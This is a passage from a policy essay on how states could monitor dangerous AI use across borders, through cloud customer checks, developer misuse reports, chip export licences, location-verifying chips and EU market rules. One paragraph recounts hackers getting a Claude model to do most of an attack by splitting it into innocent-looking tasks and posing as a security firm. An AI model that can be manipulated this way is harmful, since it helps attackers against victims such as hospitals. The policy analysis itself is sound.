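The last step is to restrict the customer. The operator can slow a job while the regulator investigates, stop it, or close the account. Operators do this routinely when customers break their terms of service, but they cannot reliably block a particular model because they would have to see the customer's code to recognise it. Heim and colleagues would keep enforcement separate from verification, since the police may have a reason to cut off a customer whose records look normal, and a fine may be more appropriate for a customer with irregular records. They also want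 customers to be able to appeal.

This procedure assumes that the operator and the customer are different companies. When a developer such as Google uses its own data centres, the same company fills both roles and benefits from reporting a low figure. The regulator would then need to inspect the facilities itself or rely on whistleblowers.

### What an operator can infer without reading customers' data

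| What the operator can see | What it can infer | How a customer could mislead it |
|---|---|---|
| Names, payment details, internet addresses | Who is renting | Forged documents or a front company |
| Number of chips and hours of use | The most computing the customer could have done | Very hard at one operator, easier with several |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Whether the chips are training a model or running one | Changing the pattern of work, at a cost in speed |
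| Code and data | What the work is for | Not applicable, since operators do not normally look |

The third row is the most useful for finding training runs. In 2024, a large run would typically keep tens of thousands of chips steadily busy, with regular patterns of traffic between them and little traffic to the internet. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial operators and found that they often already collect such measurements to improve their services.

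Software can learn to recognise these patterns. *Governing Through the Cloud* describes an experiment in which researchers used records of more than 3,000 jobs on a university supercomputer, and their software told ten types of AI model apart with 95% accuracy. Operators would probably do worse in practice, because researchers in this field mostly ran the jobs themselves, on a few kinds of hardware, and nobody was trying to fool the software.

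Even 95% accuracy would produce many false alarms. Suppose an operator runs 10,000 large jobs a year, of which 20 are training runs that it must report, and the software gets 5% of each kind wrong. It would catch 19 of the 20 but also flag 499 harmless jobs. The operator could not responsibly report all 518 jobs to a government, but it could ask its large customers to declare what they are running, use the software to find declarations that look wrong, and have an engineer investigate those.

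These measurements don't show which model a customer is running, what data went into it, whether anyone tested it for safety, or what it is for. A hundred chips searching for weaknesses in hospital computers look much like a hundred chips doing the same for a security company hired by the hospital. Some newer chips, including the H100, have a sealed area where a customer can prove that a particular computation took place without revealing the data. Regulators might one day require this proof from companies that train large models, but an attacker would not volunteer it.

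The operator's records are therefore mainly useful after dangerous use has occurred. The operator probably could not have warned the hospitals. But once T traces the attack to an internet address in H's data centre, the operator can look up who was renting the machine at that hour. If the operator verified that customer's identity, the record might lead investigators to a real person.

### What developers see, and whom they tell

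Developers that serve a model through their own websites and programming interfaces can examine the requests they receive. They typically run automated classifiers over requests and answers to look for signs of misuse. Investigators then search for related accounts by comparing payment details, internet addresses and behaviour. If they confirm the misuse, the developer closes the accounts and may warn the victims.

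Several American developers publish accounts of this work. In January 2025, Google reported that government-backed hackers from more than 20 countries had used its Gemini models, mostly for ordinary tasks such as research, translation and fixing code. In October 2025, OpenAI said that since it began reporting publicly in February 2024, it had disrupted more than 40 networks that broke its rules, including hackers, scams and influence campaigns.

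In August 2025, Anthropic described a case that closely resembles the hospital attack. A criminal used its Claude Code programming tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and threatened to publish it unless they paid. Some demands exceeded $500,000. Anthropic closed the accounts, built a classifier to find similar activity and passed technical details to the authorities. It could do this because the criminal was using Anthropic's own service.

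In November 2025, Anthropic reported a spying campaign by a group that it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had used Claude to attack about thirty targets worldwide and had broken into a few of them. Claude did 80–90% of the work. The hackers split the attack into small, innocent-looking tasks and pretended to work for a security company. Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September, investigated for ten days, closed accounts as it found them, and notified victims and authorities.

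Closing accounts is less effective against a customer who can open thousands. In February 2026, Anthropic said that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, to train their own models on the answers. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. The developers reached it through resellers, so an identity check on the account holder would have identified only the reseller.

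These numbers cover only the cases that the companies caught and chose to publish. Nobody outside knows how many they missed, so the reports do not show whether detection is improving or misuse is becoming more common. The reports are also vague about which governments received the information. Anthropic referred only to unnamed "relevant authorities". An American company would presumably go first to American agencies, and a hospital in T might hear from the developer directly, from its own government or not at all. D could easily improve this by requiring its developers to report defined kinds of misuse to one named regulator within a fixed time. That regulator would then have to decide whether to tell T.

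### Which of these powers are law

Some of the powers that a home state would need are in force, but governments created most of them for other purposes.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| US CLOUD Act | In force since 2018 | Makes providers under US jurisdiction produce data held abroad when they receive a valid legal order |
| US customer-check rule for cloud companies | Proposed in January 2024, apparently never made final | Would make them identify all foreign customers and report large training runs |
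| Remote Access Security Act | Passed by the House, not law | Would extend US export controls to remote use of chips |
| Cloud Security Act | Introduced in June 2026 | Would let cloud companies report suspected misuse voluntarily |
| US interim rule on remote access | In force since 19 November 2026 | Requires licences for chips in data centres that serve certain foreign companies on a large scale |
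| EU e-Evidence Regulation | In application since August 2026 | Lets authorities in one member state order data from a provider in another |
| China's National Intelligence Law | In force since 2017 | Makes citizens and companies assist intelligence work when directed |

In 2013, American investigators obtained a warrant for emails from an account that Microsoft stored in Ireland. Microsoft refused to hand them over, and an appeals court agreed that the warrant did not cover data stored abroad. Congress passed the CLOUD (Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data) Act in 2018, while the case was before the Supreme Court. The Act requires providers to produce data in their "possession, custody, or control" wherever they store it.

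The Act lets investigators retrieve records in a particular investigation. It does not require operators to verify customers, measure compute or report anything on their own initiative. If O were the United States, investigators could use the Act to get the attacker's file after the hospital attack, but the file might contain a false name.

The rule that the US Department of Commerce proposed in January 2024 would have filled that gap. American cloud companies and their foreign resellers would have had to verify the identities and beneficial owners of all their foreign customers, and report any that trained a very large model. Commerce could have restricted customers, or whole jurisdictions, with a pattern of malicious hacking. An advisory committee to the US government had already criticised such broad identity checks as ineffective against hackers, intrusive and bad for American companies'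 competitiveness. Heim and colleagues noted that Commerce would also have had no explicit power to stop a foreign customer from training a model that might be dangerous later. President Trump revoked the underlying AI order in January 2025, and the rule appears to have gone no further.

American policy has since concentrated on China. Commerce advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that renting out computing power was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could therefore rent one. The Remote Access Security Act would close this gap. The House passed it 369 to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, but the Senate has not passed it. The more modest Cloud Security Act would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to Commerce,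 according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). One of its sponsors said that companies needed "legal clarity" to do so, which suggests that some of them fear liability for telling the government about their customers.

In November, without waiting for Congress, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Rules of this kind take effect while the agency is still collecting comments. It requires a licence for advanced chips in any data centre worldwide that provides a significant volume of compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres must investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners. Compute for recommending products or posts is exempt.

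Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) explains that "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure that American export rules use for chips. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s, a fiftieth of the number needed to reach the old training threshold in 90 days. Data centres that already provide such services have until mid-February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, to obtain a licence.

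This is the closest thing in force to a worldwide customer check for AI compute, but it sorts customers by nationality and how much compute they rent, not by what they do with it. The hospital attacker would pass if state U were not on the list. Even if it were, the attacker could pass by renting only a hundred chips.

The EU and China appear to have no equivalent duty for companies to look for dangerous AI use and report it. The EU's e-Evidence Regulation applies to companies that offer services in the Union, wherever they keep the data. They normally have ten days to comply with an order for data, or eight hours in an emergency. Like the CLOUD Act, the regulation helps investigators who already have a case. China requires network companies to register their users' real names, and its intelligence law could give officials access to a Chinese operator's records from abroad.

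### When the host state forbids disclosure

O's law may require an operator to make a report that H's law prohibits. If H is in the EU, the main obstacle is Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Under this article, a foreign court's or regulator's order to hand over personal data can be recognised in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. The operator may still use the GDPR's other grounds for sending data abroad, but these are narrow, and an operator that misjudges them risks a heavy fine.

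Article 48 restricts compute reports only when they contain personal data, because the GDPR protects people and not companies. An operator could tell O that a company had used 40,000 chips for three months without disclosing personal data, as long as it left out employees' names. But the hospital attacker may be an individual, and O would then need the name. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has also required cloud companies to prevent foreign governments from obtaining non-personal data held in the Union where this would conflict with EU or national law. An operator would therefore have to check even a purely corporate report against trade-secret rules.

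China's Data Security Law of 2021 is stricter. Article 36 bars anyone in China from giving data stored there, personal or not, to a foreign judicial or law-enforcement body without the Chinese authorities' approval. The authorities can fine violators up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000) and, in serious cases, close the business. American operators are a weak source of information about China anyway, because Chinese partner companies run Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud regions on the mainland.

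Under the CLOUD Act, a provider can ask an American court to cancel an order if the customer is a foreigner living abroad and complying risks breaking the law of a country that has a CLOUD Act agreement with the United States. Britain and Australia have such agreements. The EU has been negotiating one since 2019, so an operator with a data centre in Germany has to rely on the court's general willingness to weigh German interests.

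A treaty could remove most of the conflict, since Article 48 expressly accepts orders based on one. *Governing Through the Cloud* proposes a variation for allies in which the operator would report to the government of the customer's country, which would then share some of the information with the United States. In the running case, the operator would report to U. This would avoid most of the legal conflict, but it depends on U's government wanting the information. Two earlier transatlantic agreements, Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, covered commercial data transfers, and the EU's highest court struck down both because they did not sufficiently protect Europeans' privacy.

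### Whether this is global enforcement by other means

A reporting duty of this kind passes the earlier test for a global enforcer, but host states may see the distinction as a formality. If American operators run most of the large data centres in H, an American rule on who may rent chips, on which H had no vote, determines what people in H can do.

Host states also have reasons to doubt that the United States would use its access only for safety. *Governing Through the Cloud* reports that in 2022 the US government used its foreign intelligence powers to obtain data from more than 42,000 Microsoft accounts. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) quotes France's AI Commission's complaint that Biden's order would help in "reinforcing American dominance by slowing the development of foreign AI capabilities". American politicians sometimes cite a similar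 effect as a benefit. John Moolenaar, who chairs the Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the November rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced* (2026) because it would "help protect America's lead in the AI race".

Defenders of reporting can reply that the duty could be narrow, so that O receives a customer's identity and chip count but never its data. The duty could also be reciprocal, with H receiving the same information about its own territory, and O could notify H of every report.

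Some evidence suggests that reciprocity can work. Under the CLOUD Act agreement between the United States and Britain, each country's authorities can send orders directly to the other's companies. The US Justice Department counted about 20,000 British requests to American companies in the first two years, and 63 American requests to British ones. The agreement has clearly been useful to Britain, which has fewer big technology companies. But Britain is a close US ally, and most host states could not expect the same terms.

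Notification is more difficult because the customer may work for H's own intelligence service, in which case telling H warns the attacker. O would want an exception for such cases, and H would suspect O of using it constantly. One compromise is to let O delay a notice for a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, but require it to publish how often it does so. H would eventually learn of every report and could then inspect the data centre itself.

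On those terms, the reply seems right that a home state is not enforcing its law abroad when it asks its own companies for a few facts and shares them. But this does not justify the November rule, which is neither reciprocal nor limited to American companies. It applies to a Malaysian operator in Malaysia because the chips contain American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security also says that it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion", and lists import restrictions and new chip licence requirements among the possible consequences. The rule is the disputed case from the earlier test and, whatever its merits as policy towards China, it is a poor model for a monitoring regime.

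### Splitting the work, losing trust and changing operators

Customers can avoid a threshold by dividing their work, just as bank clients break a large payment into several small ones, a practice called structuring. An operator may miss this because it cannot see a customer's accounts with its competitors.

Heim and colleagues argue that splitting a training run to stay below the threshold is harder than it sounds. A new generation of models has usually needed about ten times as much compute as the last. If the threshold is just above the current generation, a developer would need more than ten operators to keep its next model below the threshold at each, and few operators have enough chips. Their argument doesn't hold for smaller increases in compute, since a run of 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations needs only two operators. The developer can do this without connecting them, by training for six weeks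 with one, saving the half-finished model and continuing with the other.

A second threshold, for the number of chips in use at once, would catch this trick, because each half of the run still needs the whole cluster. The November rule sets its limit this way and counts data centres together if they are linked to work as one. Several unconnected sites with 700 H100s each would apparently fall outside it.

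A small attacker could avoid notice more simply, by splitting its rentals. The hospital attacker could rent 25 chips from each of four operators, and none of them would see anything unusual. O's regulator could connect the accounts if all four operators had their headquarters in O and each had verified the same owner. Otherwise the operators or their regulators would have to compare customer lists, and operators would want protection from competition law before sharing theirs with rivals.

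Honest customers may also leave for fear of spying, which could defeat the purpose of the scheme because O's companies can watch only the customers they keep. If customer checks double the chance of detecting a violation, they still increase coverage as long as the companies keep more than half of the relevant business. But customers with something to hide are likely to leave first, so coverage could fall much more than sales.

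Operators need more than a promise of neutrality to restore trust. Microsoft's president proposed in 2017 that technology companies should act as a "Digital Switzerland" and take no side in cyberattacks by governments. Five years later, the company was helping to defend Ukraine's government networks against Russia. A customer in a country on bad terms with the United States could reasonably conclude that the promise had limits. Technical protection is more convincing, because an operator that cannot read its customers' data cannot be forced to hand them over in readable form. The operator would still have the names and chip counts that O's regulator needs.

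The customer can also choose an operator with no connection to O. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) describes Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provides compute to Chinese companies from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia. Megaspeed is also suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China in violation of American export controls. Because it is not an American company, a duty on American operators to check their customers would not have applied to it. The United States had another way to reach it because it depended on American chips.

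## Conditions on chip exports and market access

Many other foreign operators also need American chips, and most operators and developers want foreign customers. Other states can use these needs to get information. State S, the chip supplier's home, can block chip exports unless the buyer accepts inspections. State T can bar a company from selling there unless it keeps records and hands them over on request. Neither state acts on foreign soil without permission, because the company or its host government accepts the terms in exchange for chips or market access.

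How much a state can ask of an operator depends on the operator's alternatives. Suppose an operator in H expects to make $100 million from a shipment of American chips and $70 million from the best chips it could get elsewhere. It will accept conditions that cost up to $30 million in paperwork, security and lost customers. If S asks for more, the operator will buy elsewhere and S will learn nothing about who rents the chips.

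### A chip licence from application to withdrawal

Whether an American exporter needs a licence depends on the chip's performance, its destination and the buyer's owners. The United States already required licences to export the most powerful chips to China, and in October 2023 it extended the requirement to more than forty other countries, including Vietnam and the Gulf states but not Malaysia. A rule issued in President Biden's last days in office would have extended it to nearly the whole world, but the Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply.

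If H is on the list, the exporter applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security and names the buyer, any middlemen, the final user and the purpose. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy can review the application and normally have 30 days to give their opinion. If they disagree, the case moves up through committees. The whole process should take no more than 90 days unless the case reaches the president. Officials can also visit the buyer for a pre-licence check before they decide.

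Approvals usually come with conditions. Washington allows Nvidia's H200 chip into China case by case (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Under a January 2026 rule, a laboratory in the United States must first test the chips, and the buyer must have procedures to keep out unauthorised remote users. The Bureau's 2024 programme for trusted data centres is closer to a monitoring regime. Qualifying operators can receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment, but they must tell the Bureau about their customers, account for their chips and let American officials inspect their sites.

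After delivery, an official may visit to check whether the chips are there and whether the buyer is using them as the application described. The host state has to agree to the visit. In China, Ministry of Commerce officials arrange the visit and attend it.

The Bureau can put pressure on governments that refuse checks. Under a policy from October 2022, a host government has 60 days to allow a check. If it doesn't, the Bureau can put the company on its Unverified List, which makes exporting to it slower and riskier. After another 60 days without a check, the Bureau can move the company to the Entity List, and exporters then need a licence for nearly all American goods. In December 2022, the Bureau took about 25 Chinese companies off the Unverified List because China had allowed checks on them. The threat seems to have worked, at least for companies that wanted to keep buying and had nothing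 serious to hide.

The Bureau can also suspend or revoke a licence without notice. This stops future shipments but does not recover chips already delivered, so the Bureau has most leverage over operators that are still expanding. An operator that has all the chips it wants can turn the inspectors away and lose little for several years.

In 2024, the Bureau had only about a dozen export control officers abroad, and a single officer in Singapore covered most of Southeast Asia as well as Australia. These officers and their colleagues completed about 1,500 checks in the 2023 fiscal year, a record at the time, on goods of every kind. The Bureau handles roughly 40,000 licence applications a year, so the checks could have reached at most 4% of them. In the earlier formula for coverage, this keeps *p* low for any data centre that nobody already suspects. Ansari (2026) similarly argues in *Hardware-Level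 Governance of AI Compute* that export controls depend on someone being able to verify how a buyer uses a chip and notice if it goes elsewhere, but do not themselves provide any means of doing so.

Tips are a cheaper source of information, and an engineer who unpacks servers in Johor may know more about them than an officer who visits once. In May 2026, the US Senate unanimously passed a bill to reward people who report illegal exports (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026).

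### What the Gulf states agreed to

In May 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw five gigawatts of power. That is fifty times as much as the example American data centre in the Carnegie Endowment's estimate. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement for up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. A fifth would go to G42, an Emirati company, and the rest to American companies operating there.

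The approvals that followed were much smaller. In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each, or their equivalent. The November 2026 rule on remote access applies at 760 H100s. Each allocation is more than 40 times that number, and the GB300 is a faster chip. Commerce said that both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", but it did not publish them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the United States learns who rents these chips or only that the chips have not been moved.

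Some of the known terms do not concern monitoring. G42 had already removed Chinese equipment from its systems to secure a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft. The Emirates also promised to invest in American data centres at least as large as the ones at home. This benefits the United States commercially, but it would not help anyone find the hospital attacker.

American companies would operate most of the Abu Dhabi campus, so the United States would be both O and S there. It could get customer records from the companies and use the licence to obtain visits to the building. The two powers are stronger together than either is alone, and having both may be the arrangement's most useful feature for monitoring.

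### Chips that report their location

The Chip Security Act, proposed in Congress, would require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" for detecting illegal diversion. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists several mechanisms that would qualify. Inspectors could count the chips on site, an American company that controls them could certify that none are missing, or the chips could respond to signals from a trusted server. The Secretary of Commerce could also approve other methods.

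The signalling method uses the speed of light. The server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server times the round trip. Then:

distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

A smuggler can delay a chip's reply to a server but cannot make it arrive sooner, so a reply after 4 milliseconds means that the chip is within 600 kilometres of the server. A chip in Johor, just across the water from Singapore, could easily reply to a Singapore server in that time. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 17 milliseconds.

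A smuggler could still cheat by extracting the secret key and having another computer near Singapore respond in the chip's place, or by disconnecting the chip. A chip's failure to respond is weak evidence of smuggling, because honest operators also switch chips off and run them on closed networks. The signals are therefore most useful for deciding which buildings a dozen inspectors should visit first. They also wouldn't expose the hospital attacker, whose rented chips are where the operator said they would be.

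*The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that engineers have demonstrated the method on H100 chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him they could do it, though never in writing.

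Supporters also see a commercial benefit. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group, argues that the Bureau now has to choose between broad restrictions, which push buyers towards Chinese chips, and generous exports, which smugglers exploit. If officials could verify where chips were, they could approve more sales. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that the added software could give attackers a new way in. China has made a stronger complaint. In July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" in a chip made for the Chinese market, and cited American calls for tracking. Such security concerns can give buyers a reason to choose other suppliers.

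As worded, the bill could be implemented weakly. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the text a House committee passed in March 2026 requires only one of the listed methods, allows inspections to be merely "periodic", and gives Commerce up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman is a blogger without legal training, but is right that an operator who knows when the inspectors are coming can borrow chips for the day of the inspection.

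Congress may soon legislate on chip exports to China. A senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill on 8 December 2026, and the House could vote on it that week (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). The bill takes language from the Chip Security Act and two other export-control bills (Hindustan Times, 2026, *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions*). One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would stop sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. None of these measures was law on 9 December.

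More ambitious designs would have the chip count its own operations or prove what it has computed. Ansari rates 20 such mechanisms and finds that those most useful for verifying a treaty are the least ready. The counting mechanism would take between 18 months and four years to develop, then about four more years to spread widely enough. By then, more countries may be able to make good chips that lack it.

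### What the November accord commits its members to

In mid-November 2026, the Financial Times reported that nine governments had agreed to protect AI technologies and supply networks from risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026). The agreement, called the San Francisco Declaration, had ten signatories, but the first count left out Singapore. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists the others as the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Britain.

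The members of the San Francisco Declaration agreed that they want to protect sensitive technologies, which include software and know-how as well as goods, and critical infrastructure such as ports, power grids and communications networks (Times of Oman, *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration*, 2026). The declaration calls for stronger enforcement of each member's own policies and proposes five working groups, one of them on security and resilience.

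The declaration's commitments are political. It creates no tariffs, trade bans or treaty obligations, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). The reported terms also do not require a member to check an operator's customers, inspect a data centre or warn another member about dangerous use, so the declaration does not amount to a monitoring regime.

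It belongs to Pax Silica, an American initiative on AI supply chains that by June had 24 member countries, plus the European Union and Taiwan. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* calls the initiative promising but reports criticism that it is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States. A related American project may do more for monitoring. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) describes a proposed system, starting in Panama, that would compare cargo manifests, customs declarations and shipping records to find suspicious shipments. Such a system might have detected the gap between Malaysia's and China's figures for servers. The State Department has offered up to $50 million for the project, but Bureaucracy Times could not confirm by 17 November that anyone had received the money.

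### Selling AI in the European Union

Customs officers can stop a shipment of chips, but they cannot stop an AI model that arrives over the internet. Regulators in the destination market rely instead on the company's wish to sell there lawfully. The EU's AI Act covers any developer that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based.

A developer outside the Union must first appoint an authorised representative inside it, in writing. This person or company must confirm that the developer has prepared its technical documentation, keep a copy for ten years and answer requests from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. A representative that believes the developer is breaking its obligations must resign and tell the AI Office why. The Union can therefore question someone within its own territory and, to some extent,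 rely on the representative to report violations.

The AI Office can demand documents and other information from the developer. It can test the model through the developer's online service or by examining the source code, and the Commission can order the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The strictest duties, including reporting serious incidents, apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of free, open-weight models need a representative only if their model is in this category. National regulators supervise most other AI systems.

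Suppose T is an EU member and the developer in D sells its model there. The AI Office could find out whether the developer had tested the model's hacking skills before release, and how it had responded to the results. It could not get the attacker's name, which only the operator might have. Renting out chips does not make a company the provider of an AI model, so the Act gives the AI Office no general right to the operator's customer file. To get the file, the Union would have to attach a separate condition to the sale of cloud services.

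A developer can also avoid conditions on market access by staying out of the market. In 2024, Meta decided not to offer some of its new open-weight models in the EU, citing the regulatory environment. An attacker in U could still download such a model, rent chips in H and target hospitals in the EU, but the EU would have lost its right to the developer's records.

Few states could copy the Union. In *Global AI Governance—Part 2*, Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer expect that only a handful of "regulatory oligarchs" can enforce their rules on foreign developers. They advise other states to regulate the local businesses that adapt and use AI models, and to jointly influence developers through technical standards. Under the AI Act, a company that follows the official European standards is presumed to comply with the law, and in many standards bodies each country has one vote. Setting standards is slow,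 but a state with a small market has more influence over a standard than over a company that can do without its customers.

### Ports, stock exchanges and swap markets

Regulators in other industries have attached conditions to entry for decades, and shipping has the oldest of these arrangements. A foreign ship in harbour is on the port state's territory, so the port state's inspectors can board it without asking the flag state, the country where it is registered. After the tanker *Amoco Cadiz* broke up off Brittany in 1978, European governments agreed in the Paris Memorandum of 1982 to coordinate these inspections. The memorandum now has 27 active members, including Canada.

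Their inspectors make about 17,000 inspections a year and detain about 4% of the ships until the owners fix the most serious faults. High-risk ships are due for inspection every five or six months, and low-risk ones every two or three years. Inspectors enter the results in a shared database, so a ship that passed in Rotterdam doesn't need the same inspection in Hamburg a week later. Each member's share of the inspections reflects the traffic through its ports. Ships that inspectors keep detaining can lose access to every port in the region, for at least three months the first time.

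Market states could copy the shared record and the shared ban. If twenty of them accepted a single examination of each operator and jointly excluded any operator that refused it, operators would have less paperwork, and even the smallest state would have the leverage of the whole market. But a port inspector can see a rusty lifeboat, whereas a visit to an operator's sales office in T would reveal nothing about the machines in H. Ships return to port repeatedly, but a chip leaves S only once, so a regulator has more opportunities to act through market access than through control over a shipment.

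Stock-market regulators have used market access to get information from inside a reluctant state. The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the firms that audit companies listed on American exchanges. For more than a decade, China did not let the Board fully inspect audit firms in mainland China or Hong Kong, citing state secrets and national sovereignty. In 2020, Congress passed a law that would ban trading in a company's shares if the Board could not inspect its auditor for three consecutive years. Well over a hundred Chinese companies faced removal from American exchanges.

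In August 2022, China gave in and agreed to let the Board choose which firms and audits to inspect, see complete working papers and interview staff. More than 30 of the Board's employees then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong examining eight audits by KPMG's mainland Chinese arm and PwC's Hong Kong arm, and found serious deficiencies in seven. In December, the Board announced that it had obtained full access, and Congress shortened the deadline for any future refusal to two years.

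China's agreement to audit inspections is the best evidence that a market condition can get inspectors into a jurisdiction that had kept them out, even one with a blocking law. The threat was credible, the demand was narrow, and China could end the threat by meeting the demand. But two weeks before the agreement, five big Chinese state-owned companies said they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. Their audits may have been the ones China most wanted to protect. A similar condition for AI could lead ordinary operators to accept inspections while the operators of sensitive data centres give up their foreign customers.

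The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives in the United States, lets foreign swap dealers follow their home rules if it finds those rules comparable to American ones. This is called substituted compliance. Swaps are contracts in which two parties exchange payments, such as a fixed interest rate for a variable one. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress extended American rules to swaps activity abroad that has a "direct and significant" connection with commerce in the United States. The Commission accepts comparable foreign rules because about half of the hundred or so registered dealers are based outside the country, and their own regulators already had rules for them.

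In December 2013, the Commission accepted many of the rules of Australia, Canada, the European Union, Hong Kong, Japan and Switzerland. It compares the aims and results of the rules rather than their wording, and can accept a jurisdiction's rules on risk management while rejecting those on reporting. The dealer stays registered in the United States, and the Commission keeps the power to examine and punish it.

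For AI, country T could accept country O's customer checks instead of running its own if O's regulator agreed to share the records T needs. But T would have to find out whether O enforces its rules, because comparing the two countries' laws would not show whether O's regulator ever reads the records. A proposed International AI Organization would judge enforcement for all members and make trade depend on the result.

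### Where the leverage runs out

The best-placed state can lose its advantage. American companies design most AI chips today, but Huawei and other Chinese companies make alternatives and have a strong incentive to offer them without inspections. As those chips improve, the $30 million margin in the earlier example shrinks. If S keeps its conditions the same, more buyers will refuse them, possibly starting with those that have the most to hide.

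Buyers can avoid these conditions by smuggling American chips, and each condition that S adds to lawful sales makes smuggling a little more attractive. Host states can help close this route. In July 2025, Malaysia began requiring companies to get a permit and give 30 days' notice before exporting or reshipping American AI chips. The permits and notices give a Malaysian regulator its own record of these shipments.

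Large states can retaliate against conditions on chip exports. In October 2025, China announced export controls on rare earths, metals that chip factories and many other industries need, and applied them even to some foreign goods containing small amounts of Chinese material. After the Chinese and US presidents met later that month, China suspended these controls for a year. The United States suspended for the same period a rule that had extended its export restrictions to companies majority-owned by firms on its lists. The rule was a serious measure against front companies, but the United States suspended it because it needed the metals. The dispute continues, and *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports China's reaction to the three chip bills now in the defence bill.

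Market states face pressure too. In August 2025, President Trump threatened to impose tariffs and limit chip exports on countries whose digital taxes or regulations he considered discriminatory. If he did this to the EU, US leverage over chip supply would counter the EU's leverage over market access, and Europe might have to choose between asking American developers for records and buying American chips.

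Trade law leaves governments considerable room to set such conditions. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) generally may not restrict exports, except to protect essential security interests. China challenged the American chip controls at the WTO in December 2022. The United States maintains that it alone can judge its security interests, a position that WTO panels have rejected in other cases. But a government that loses can appeal to the WTO's appeals body, which has lacked the judges to hear cases since 2019, so the dispute usually remains unresolved.

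An older case about shrimp is a better guide to designing a market condition. The United States banned shrimp from countries that did not make their fishing boats protect sea turtles. In 1998, the WTO's appeal judges objected because the ban required other countries to adopt essentially the American programme and treated some of them worse than others. The United States then began to accept programmes of comparable effectiveness, and in 2001 the judges allowed the ban. A state that admits only operators following its own form of customer check is likewise requiring other countries to copy its programme. It could probably avoid this problem through substituted compliance, which means accepting foreign checks that are comparably effective.

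Governments also use conditions to make money. Since January 2026, the United States has charged a 25% tariff on H200 chips that arrive from Taiwan for testing before going on to China. A government that earns more by letting more chips go to China has a reason to be lenient with the buyers. Conditions that protect a national lead have the opposite problem, since a buyer can meet every safety requirement and still be refused. In both cases, buyers have less reason to be honest, because honesty no longer determines whether they get the chips.

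### Consent or coercion

Defenders of conditions point out that no state has a general right to another's chips or customers. H can reject the terms and keep full control of its territory. If it accepts, American officials enter the data centre at its invitation and for a purpose it knows about. H can also bargain, as the Emirates did. On this view, a licence with inspections respects H's sovereignty more than a secret search does, and helps H more than a refusal to sell would.

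Critics reply that a choice means little when one country supplies most of the world's AI computing power. H's universities, hospitals and companies need the chips, and a small state may sign because it has few other suppliers. The conditions can also still apply after the sale, as those of the November rule on remote access do.

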